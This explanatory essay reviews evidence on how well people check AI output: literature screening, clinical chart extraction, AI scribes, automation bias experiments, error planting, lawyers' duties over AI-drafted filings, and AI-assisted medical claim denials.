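Figalová and colleagues measured both the work a first pass creates and what it finds. One experienced reviewer, a team of four trained students and seven AI runs each screened the same 1,131 records. Any record that a workflow kept would need a full-text reading. Recall here refers to the 316 eligible papers:

| Workflow | Records kept | Recall |
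|---|---|---|
| Two human workflows and two GPT-5.4 runs, about 100 records at a time | 42.2% to 45.0% | 82.3% to 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, 10 records at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, about 100 records at a time | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, about 100 records at a time | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 did about as well as people on both measures when it received the records in batches. How the researchers submitted the records mattered as much as which model they used, since both models missed about a third of the eligible papers when they received all the records at once. A test of GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform in a workflow that uses it differently.

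Gemini 3.1 had the highest recall, but it kept about 164 more records than the single reviewer and found only about 3 more eligible papers. That is roughly 55 extra full-text readings for each extra eligible paper. The single reviewer spent 1,176 minutes on the screening. If finding and assessing a full text takes more than about 7 minutes, the extra 164 would take more time than Gemini 3.1 saved on screening.

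GPT-5.4 doesn't have this problem, because it kept about as many records as people did. Each of its batched runs took about an hour of computing and an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of human attention, not counting the time spent writing the instructions.

The true recall of every workflow is probably lower than the table shows. The researchers checked a full text only if at least one of four workflows had kept the record, so eligible papers that all four missed aren't counted. Those four were the two human workflows, one GPT-5.4 run and Gemini 3. Gemini 3.1 wasn't among them, so eligible papers that only it had kept didn't count towards its recall. The person who judged all the full texts had also been the single reviewer. Figalová and colleagues conclude that such models should not exclude records on their own when missing one could have serious consequences.

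### When checking is quicker than doing the work

Checking an AI's answers saves time if checking and correcting them takes less time, on average, than doing the work by hand. Suppose an answer takes 2 minutes to find by hand and 1 minute to check, and the expert has to find it by hand whenever the AI is wrong. The AI then saves time if fewer than half its answers are wrong. If checking takes 1.8 minutes, the AI saves time only if fewer than one in ten are wrong.

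The gain is largest when most of the work is searching and the AI points to the right passage. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each extracted data from 10 patients' charts by hand and checked a model's output for 10 others on a screen that showed each value with its source. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. For the date of diagnosis, which can be anywhere in hundreds of notes, the median time fell from 65 seconds to 13.

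The clinicians saved no significant time on smoking history, previous appendectomy or the type of bowel disease, which are easier to find. The screen didn't show when the model had missed a value, so the clinicians may have been faster partly because they didn't search for what it had left out.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* found a smaller gain on published clinical trials. With AI suggestions to check, two researchers took 83.3 seconds per extraction instead of 113.9, and their accuracy was 0.85 instead of 0.80.

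Summaries have done less well. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients. They took 9.45 minutes with an AI summary and 10.30 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Accuracy was also about the same. Yet 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would save them time, a good reason to distrust surveys that ask users how much time a tool saves.

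Physicians who relied on the summaries more did finish faster. But they chose when to rely on them, so the summaries may have been most useful on easy cases. Practice made a bigger difference than the AI, cutting the average time from 12.50 minutes on the first patient to 8.57 on the last. The summaries listed their sources at the bottom, and some physicians wanted to see the sources without scrolling. Verma and colleagues tested an early design, and a later version that put each source beside its claim might do better.

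AI can also improve a review without shortening it. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of summaries, about half of them with CARE's flags, and took just over 11 minutes per review either way. They found 50.4% of the omissions without the flags, while the clinicians and CARE together identified 79.0%, counting every omission CARE displayed even if the clinician didn't act on it. With the flags, the clinicians themselves marked 60.3%, but the increase from 50.4% was not statistically significant. An automated check found similar reductions in omissions in the final summaries with and without CARE.

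### Whether saved minutes become usable time

Other work may take up the few minutes saved on a task. The best evidence comes from AI scribes, whose notes doctors still have to check. A study at five US hospitals linked the scribes to 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day, or 10%, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and clinicians saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

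TechTarget reports that these savings are per eight hours of scheduled patient time, so a doctor with 40 such hours a week would save about 80 minutes on documentation. If a visit takes 30 minutes, an extra half visit would use only 15 of those minutes. The other 65 could have gone to longer conversations, other paperwork or a less exhausting day. Those may be worthwhile, but they won't shorten a waiting list. Clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes and saw one extra patient a week, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

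A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that one scribe, Nabla, cut documentation time by nearly 10% compared with working as usual. The other, from Microsoft, made no significant difference, so a hospital can't assume that one product's results apply to another.

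In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed family doctors at work. An ambient scribe cut documentation time by 42.7 seconds per consultation, even though the doctors had to review every summary. That would add up to about 18 minutes over 25 consultations, but the consultations took as long as before, so the doctors gained no time to see another patient.

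## What human reviewers catch and miss

The calculations so far mostly assume that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, such as 80%. In experiments, reviewers catch from less than a third to more than four-fifths, depending on the error, and they also change some correct answers. Automation bias is one reason.

Reviewers can miss an AI's errors in two ways. They can accept a wrong output, such as a "no damage" label on a house with a collapsed wall. They can also overlook something the AI didn't flag, such as a second damaged house in a photograph where the AI labeled only one. Carefully checking every label prevents the first mistake but not the second.

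### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

People who check the same thing every day and never find a problem stop paying attention. "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error," Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. The consultant Leigh Coney adds that experts judge work quickly by recognising patterns. An output with the right structure, a plausible conclusion and a professional tone looks like good work, so the expert passes it without a closer look.

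Rare errors also cause trouble for reviewers who stay alert. Suppose a reviewer doubts 70% of an AI's wrong values and 5% of its right ones. If 200 of 1,000 values are wrong, the reviewer will doubt 140 wrong values and 40 right ones, so most of the doubts are justified. If only 10 are wrong, the reviewer will doubt 7 wrong values and about 50 right ones. A reviewer who keeps looking into doubts and finding that the AI was right will sensibly start to look into fewer of them.

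Most experiments can't measure this effect, because researchers include many errors so they have enough to count. In the two experiments below, the AI was wrong on 57% of the scored items for emissions tables and 22% for patient messages. Reviewers would probably do worse with an AI that made one mistake in 200.

### Checking figures with the source in view

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed an emissions table, the figure given for a particular year and category, and the rules for what counted. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves and modelled the errors on real mistakes by language models.

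Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a 75-pence bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

The early errors and the bonus made no meaningful difference, but the typing requirement did. Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, whether wrong or correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. As the abstract stresses, the extra effort led people to accept more errors, but it did not make their answers worse overall.

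Neither accuracy is impressive, since a participant who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%. The kind of error mattered much more than anything the researchers varied:

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the rules for what to count | 31% |

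Participants did even worse on one of the correct figures, which only 21% accepted. To see that it was correct, they needed to know about two different ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity.

The errors that survive a review therefore cluster where the material is hard to interpret. Beck and colleagues point out that this could favour companies that report their emissions unclearly. Errors in medical text can also be hard to spot. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, gives the example of an AI that suggests a check-up in six months for a glaucoma patient who needs one in three months. The suggestion looks plausible because six months is a normal interval.

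A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the half who viewed AI favourably.

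The experiment doesn't show that every team should hire sceptics. The researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Most of the scored figures were wrong, which also favoured the sceptics. With an AI that is nearly always right, routinely rejecting its figures could easily introduce more errors than it corrects. Since no group worked without AI suggestions, the experiment can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of reading emissions tables.

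### Strict marks and lenient marks

Researchers can isolate the effect of the AI more cleanly by keeping the error the same and changing only who supposedly made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a randomly assigned label attributing the mark to either a colleague or an AI. A list on the screen showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while the others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

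| Mark of 5 out of 10 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the "colleague" label. The unadjusted averages differ by only about 14%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

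The table also shows that the label was a small part of the problem. The original mark was three points off. Even when it carried a colleague's name, the teachers' own marks were well over a point off on average, although they could work out the right mark from a list in front of them. People stay close to the first number they see, and an AI label made this somewhat worse in one direction only.

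Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark, although the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the main result to people reading strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their own marks, and they rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations.

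If the pattern holds elsewhere, it would matter most for decisions where the AI's mistake disadvantages someone, such as a rejected insurance claim for a damaged house. But grading relies on judgement, and graders have their own habits. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with damage labels or medical records.

### What doctors miss

Peter May and colleagues planted errors in simulated discharge summaries, which sum up a patient's hospital stay. The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that conflicted with the rest of the text. Oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of them, according to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%, though both models are now old. Gemma 3 27B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, found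 only 35.6%, so a hospital that chose it for privacy reasons would have a checker that finds fewer errors than its doctors do.

These figures measure recall, so a program that flagged every sentence would score 100%. The researchers warn that false alarms and inappropriate corrections remain a concern. The cases were also invented, which removed the specialists' main advantage. A doctor who has treated a patient may know that a summary is wrong even when it is consistent. The result still shows that a specialist's signature is weak evidence that a long document contains no mistakes.

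Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on shorter texts, AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited each reply before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, including factual mistakes and harmful omissions.

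Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Surveying doctors about such a tool would therefore reassure a hospital even if the doctors were sending out most of the errors.

The study was small and had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, so it doesn't show how many mistakes doctors would have made without drafts. Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Careful rejection mostly doesn't explain this low figure, because the software wrote a draft for every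 message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

Doctors seem to edit a lot when they often find errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. The doctors could report only the errors they had noticed.

### Does a person make the result better?

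There is a good argument for human review, because people know things the AI doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when they had contextual information unavailable to the AI. People are also good at catching absurd errors. Most participants spotted the mistyped emissions figures, and the drone researchers withheld the whole map of Dekle Beach when its labels made no sense.

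But people also overrule correct output. The contract lawyers rejected a third of the relevant documents that the software had ranked for them. In the radiology experiment, context improved the doctors' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence.

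The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a suspicious shadow is four times as likely in patients who have it as in patients who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of the condition at about 31%. If the AI then flags the same shadow, the radiologist has learned almost nothing new. But a radiologist who counts the flag as a second, independent sign of the same strength will raise the estimate to 64%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to assign a case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

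How much harm the overruling does depends on how good the AI is. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who doubts 70% of wrong values and 5% of right ones, and suppose that this reviewer corrects every wrong value doubted but also spoils every right one:

| Wrong values before review, out of 1,000 | Errors the reviewer misses | New errors the reviewer adds | Wrong values after review |
|---|---|---|---|
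| 200 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 55 |

The same reviewer halves the errors of a poor AI but nearly triples those of a good one. If *c* is the share of wrong values the reviewer corrects and *v* the share of right values they make wrong, review helps only when the AI's error rate is above *v* / (*c* + *v*), which is 6.7% here. Reducing *v* is therefore at least as important as catching more errors. If the reviewer made only 0.5% of the right values wrong, review would help at any error rate above 0.7%. This is a reason to make reviewers justify changes when the AI is already accurate, as the typing requirement mildly did.

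*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

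Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find, read and analyse new studies, and its latest results cover only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report on 1,955 results from 420 papers:

| Comparison | Older AI (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
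| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The gain of 0.53 standard deviations means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. A hospital that would otherwise rely on unaided staff should therefore expect an improvement. But on tasks where AI alone is clearly better than a person alone, adding the person has made results worse on average.

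The second comparison is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI pair, because researchers choose the better of the person alone and the AI alone after seeing the scores, and luck helps whichever comes out ahead. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 scores, luck would produce a gap of about 0.08, much less than 0.35. The results vary widely between experiments, and AI agents extracted the data with only small checks by the researchers. Since the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind current ones. Stronger AI would tend to widen the gap unless reviewers also learn when to accept its answers.

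In many of these experiments, the AI advises a person who then makes the decision, whereas in a first-pass workflow the AI searches and the person judges what it finds. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, on both comparisons, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

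### How a fluent justification persuades

Many tools give a reason for each label, partly to help the reviewer catch mistakes. This works only if the reasons are more convincing for correct labels than for wrong ones. Suppose an AI's labels are correct 80% of the time, and reviewers find its reasons convincing for 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. A convincing reason then raises the chance that a label is correct from 80% to 92%. But if reviewers find the reasons convincing for 90% of both correct and wrong labels, a convincing reason leaves the chance at 80%, although the reviewer will feel surer.

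Language models write fluent justifications for wrong answers as well as right ones. A reviewer who reads the justification first may check whether it makes sense, which it usually does, and forget to check whether the document supports it. This makes it hard to interpret the 16 answers that the expert in the Redgrave study changed after reading the AI's reasons.

In an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, people evaluated proposals with help from an AI that recommended passing or rejecting each one. When the AI gave only its recommendation, their decisions moved closer to those of four experts, but adding a written explanation removed the gain, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* by the technology consultancy Okoone. The difference was largest when the AI recommended rejection, because the explanation made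 people more willing to reject.

Labeling a text as AI-written may not make reviewers read it more critically. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested messages about public policy on 1,601 people. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. This is indirect evidence about reviewers, because the study tested political persuasion rather than document review.

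However, Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave explanations. This is compatible with the Okoone report. If explanations make people follow the AI more, and the AI is usually better than they are, their scores will rise even though they also accept more of its mistakes.

Feedback may determine whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 results. When people received explanations and also learned whether their decisions had been right, the combination tended to outperform the better of the two alone. When they received explanations without feedback, it did worse. In document review, people seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. The reanalysis compares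 different studies, so an experiment that varied feedback directly would provide much stronger evidence.

### Warnings, and judging without the AI

The cheapest remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors who had to classify images of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of cells. The table gives the share of those ten that participants got wrong:

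| Experiment | Warning | With warning | Without warning | No AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| 2 (198 online participants) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 30% | – |
| 3 (243 online participants) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments make warnings look very effective, but the benefit almost vanished when the third repeated the second. In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct and got 20% wrong. Stating the error rate instead of the accuracy may therefore help, although the difference between this group and the one told the error rate could be due to chance. A warning is easy to add, but a team shouldn't count on it to protect its results.

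Vicente and Matute also had participants classify 25 more samples after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning got 24% of the 60–40 samples wrong, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never seen the AI's suggestions. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't statistically significant.

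More than 80% of the assisted participants in that experiment said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the AI's error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed the AI on a third of the samples it got wrong. A reviewer who knows the error rate still has to recognise which answers are wrong, and a warning doesn't help with that.

The group without suggestions did far better on those ten samples, which is the best evidence here for having reviewers judge an item before they see the AI's answer. Across all 60 samples, people working alone got about 3% wrong, people with the AI about 6%, and the AI alone 17%. The AI did help on the samples with the opposite mix of cells, where it was right. People working alone got 13% of those wrong, compared with 3% to 5% for people with the AI.

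The task was easy for people and the AI made the same mistake every time, so the result won't hold for work where the AI is stronger. Vicente and Matute also didn't test the full procedure, in which someone records an answer, sees the AI's and may then change their own. Judging first means doing the work by hand, which loses most of the time the AI saves. It makes most sense for a validation sample, as Ahmadia and colleagues recommend, and for the few items where a mistake would have serious consequences.

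### Changing the work

Showing the source next to the AI's answer helped clinicians work faster and more accurately in the bowel disease study, but it isn't sufficient. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the emissions table was on the screen throughout, and more than two-thirds of participants still accepted the figure that broke a rule. Reviewers can use a source passage to confirm that a number is there, but they also need the rule that applies to judge whether it is the right number to use. The screen should therefore show that rule too, in words a reviewer can follow.

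Planted errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. American Banker reports that Coney suggests occasionally inserting mistakes into the AI's output, recording whether reviewers catch them, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If they also caught 30 real errors in the same batch, it probably contained about 50, of which about 20 remain undetected. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%.

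The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A team that planted only mistyped digits might measure a catch rate of 82% while its reviewers missed most errors of interpretation. It is therefore better to plant real errors from earlier audits than invented ones. Planting makes errors more common and gives reviewers feedback they normally lack, which might keep them alert, but Coney's proposal doesn't include a trial. Someone also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the output.

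Evidence that reviewers do better when they work more slowly is mixed. In the emissions experiment, participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more heavily on an AI's suggestion when they had little time. Limiting how many items a person reviews in an hour might prevent the worst rushing, but extra time won't help someone who doesn't understand the rule. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't help either.

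Beck and colleagues propose splitting the work, with one group deciding whether each answer is right and another correcting the rejected ones. Nobody would then be tempted to accept a wrong answer to avoid fixing it. The researchers haven't tested this. The typing requirement also discouraged people from rejecting correct figures, so the split looks most promising where the AI is often wrong.

A second AI has the best results of any remedy so far, at least for catching errors that a careful reader could find in the text. The evidence includes the discharge summaries and *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, in which researchers had Gemini and GPT models audit 28 recently updated German-language cancer guidelines. The models found mistakes that the people who wrote and updated the guidelines had left in, including a median of 16.5 language errors per document, among them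 misspelt names of chemotherapy protocols. They also found mistakes in formulas, including one in a score for chronic myeloid leukaemia that could have led a doctor to classify a high-risk patient as low-risk and choose a different first treatment.

The second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o* gives an example from resuscitation training. Judged against the training manikin's measurements, human experts often passed learners whose chest compressions were inadequate, while GPT-4o often failed learners whose compressions were adequate. If two assessors err in opposite directions, their disagreements expose many of the errors, and a third person can review just those cases. A second run of the same model is less useful because it tends to repeat the first run's mistakes, as in the screening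 study by Figalová and colleagues.

A person also has to review an AI checker's objections. Where errors are rare, most objections can be false alarms, like most of the flags in the damaged-roof example. The reviewer then has the same dull job as before and may start to dismiss every objection. Each objection should therefore include the two conflicting passages, so that the reviewer can settle it by checking the record instead of deciding which AI's output to trust.

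## Decisions that need a responsible person

People who review an accurate AI's output can make it worse, so accuracy alone doesn't justify having a person review every decision. Many laws and professional rules require it anyway. Some of these requirements are only customs from a time when machines couldn't read documents. Others are better justified because the harm is irreversible, there is no known correct answer to check against, someone must be accountable for the decision, or the person affected must be able to contest it.

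### What the four grounds support

A wrong label on a drone map may send a relief team on a wasted trip, while a wrong label used to approve a military target can kill someone. Disclosing a privileged letter falls in between, because a court can order the opponent to return the letter but can't undo what they learned from it. Irreversible harm is a strong reason to check before acting, but it doesn't show that a person should do the checking. When researchers planted errors in discharge summaries, specialists found about half of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly all. A hospital worried about irreversible mistakes should want an AI check as well as a human one.

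Some decisions also need a responsible person because they have no answer key. A hospital can usually test whether an AI correctly reports a patient's drugs by checking the chart. There is no such record of whether an asylum seeker's fear of persecution is well founded, so nobody can show that an AI judges this more or less accurately than an official does. The decision then belongs to whoever has the legal authority to make it and must give reasons for it. This reason applies to fewer decisions than people tend to assume. Whether a roof leaks or a court case exists has a definite answer, even if finding it takes some effort.

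Someone also has to answer for mistakes. A court can fine a lawyer and a medical board can suspend a doctor, but neither can punish software. A person who may face a penalty has a reason to take care, and anyone harmed by a mistake knows whom to blame. The responsible person doesn't have to look at every item, though. Senior lawyers, for example, have long answered for documents that only their juniors had read.

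To contest a decision, the person it affects has to know about it, see what it was based on and reach someone with the power to change it. The person with that power can get involved after the AI has decided. Few people contest approvals, so the need for someone to appeal to applies mainly to refusals. A workflow in which the AI may approve but only a person may refuse can therefore meet this need with far less work than reviewing everything.

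### What a lawyer's signature covers

Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every response to a request for documents. The signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry first. If the certification was improper and the lawyer had no substantial justification, the court must impose a sanction on the lawyer, the client or both. Rule 11 sets a similar duty for briefs and other papers filed with the court. Neither rule prescribes a method of inquiry or requires a perfect result.

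The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says that how much a lawyer must verify an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who reads a small set of contracts and finds the AI's summaries of them accurate would not necessarily have to read every other contract that the AI summarises. The opinion is advisory, but it accepts that, as with a validation sample, a person can take responsibility for a batch without opening every item.

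Every citation in a brief should be checked, not just a sample, because there are few of them and each is easy to look up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had invented, usually fake citations. The list had about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI reports that it had 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

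The number therefore tripled in less than ten months. Part of the rise may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. The list includes only fabrications that somebody caught and a court wrote about, and it gives no error rate because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. Legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering make these errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that reported error rates of 17% to 33% for tools that are now old. It also mentions a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

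A Delaware case shows how several people can be responsible for the same document. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and was not fined.

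Software can check whether a cited case exists, and Charlotin has built a program that looks for invented references. A lawyer is still essential because a judge has to be able to rely on somebody's word, and software can't give it. Clients can also suffer when their lawyer files false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed case-terminating sanctions over a lawyer's false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them.

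### The first ruling on AI document review

By the end of June 2026, the judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* had accepted a document review in which a language model largely replaced ordinary responsiveness review. In January, Winston & Strawn had predicted that language models would not substantially replace such review that year. The plaintiffs, LinkedIn Premium subscribers, accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn ran 25 search strings over its files and had aiR review the results, according to the New York Law Journal (2026). The tool made the "final responsiveness calls", according to LinkedIn's disclosure as quoted by Paul Hastings, and lawyers checked samples from each category.

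DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for document review. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the judge found the keyword filter and the AI review reasonable and proportional. But the plaintiffs had not objected to letting the AI make the final decisions, so the judge didn't have to rule on that point. Other judges remain free to disagree, and ComplexDiscovery reads the order as narrower than the headlines suggest because the judge weighed the burden and volume of documents in one case.

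Human review of every document seems customary here rather than essential, because LinkedIn can hand over a missed document later, a blind sample can be used to estimate how many the AI missed, and a lawyer signs for the result. Privileged documents are the main exception, since a later correction can't undo their disclosure.

The weak point is that the other side can't easily contest the result. Arnold & Porter says the judge's demand that the plaintiffs identify a specific deficiency also applies to LinkedIn's validation figures, but it is hard for them to point to documents they never received. A court could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to exchange the results of a blind sample in every large review, whether people or software did the reading.

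### Refusing to pay for medical care

A doctor's signature is little evidence of review if the doctor had no time to read the claim. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for tests and procedures it did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim.

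Cigna disputed the report. It said the system used simple matching rather than AI, and that the review denied nobody care because it came after treatment. But a patient who has already had the test can still receive the bill. On paper, a doctor made every one of these decisions, so the case is a warning about rules that require a doctor to decide.

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, requires more than a signature. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional competent in the clinical issue may refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool used in the process must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data. Regulators may inspect the tool. The law sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator who suspected a one-second review would have to prove that it wasn't a real decision.

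The largest current test is in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Its WISeR pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must seek advance approval for 41 types of service that the government considers prone to waste or fraud. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and each has its own undisclosed algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Whether a request is approved could therefore depend on the state.

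CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, so the AI can send a request towards refusal but can't refuse it alone. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. This focuses human effort where patients are most likely to need it, but a wrong approval costs Medicare money and may go unnoticed unless an audit finds it.

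Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do change outcomes. About 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the Washington Post. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed. If they had simply signed the refusals, more than twice as many patients would have gone without approval. The figures cover a short period in one state, and they don't show whether physicians were right to refuse the remaining 16%.

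The companies' pay is harder to defend. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they earn a share of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. CMS lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is available only after a provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there can be no appeal, and the company can't lose its payment that way. The EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them. The reviewer's employer also has a financial stake in refusals, which gives the reviewer a second reason to agree when the AI recommends one.

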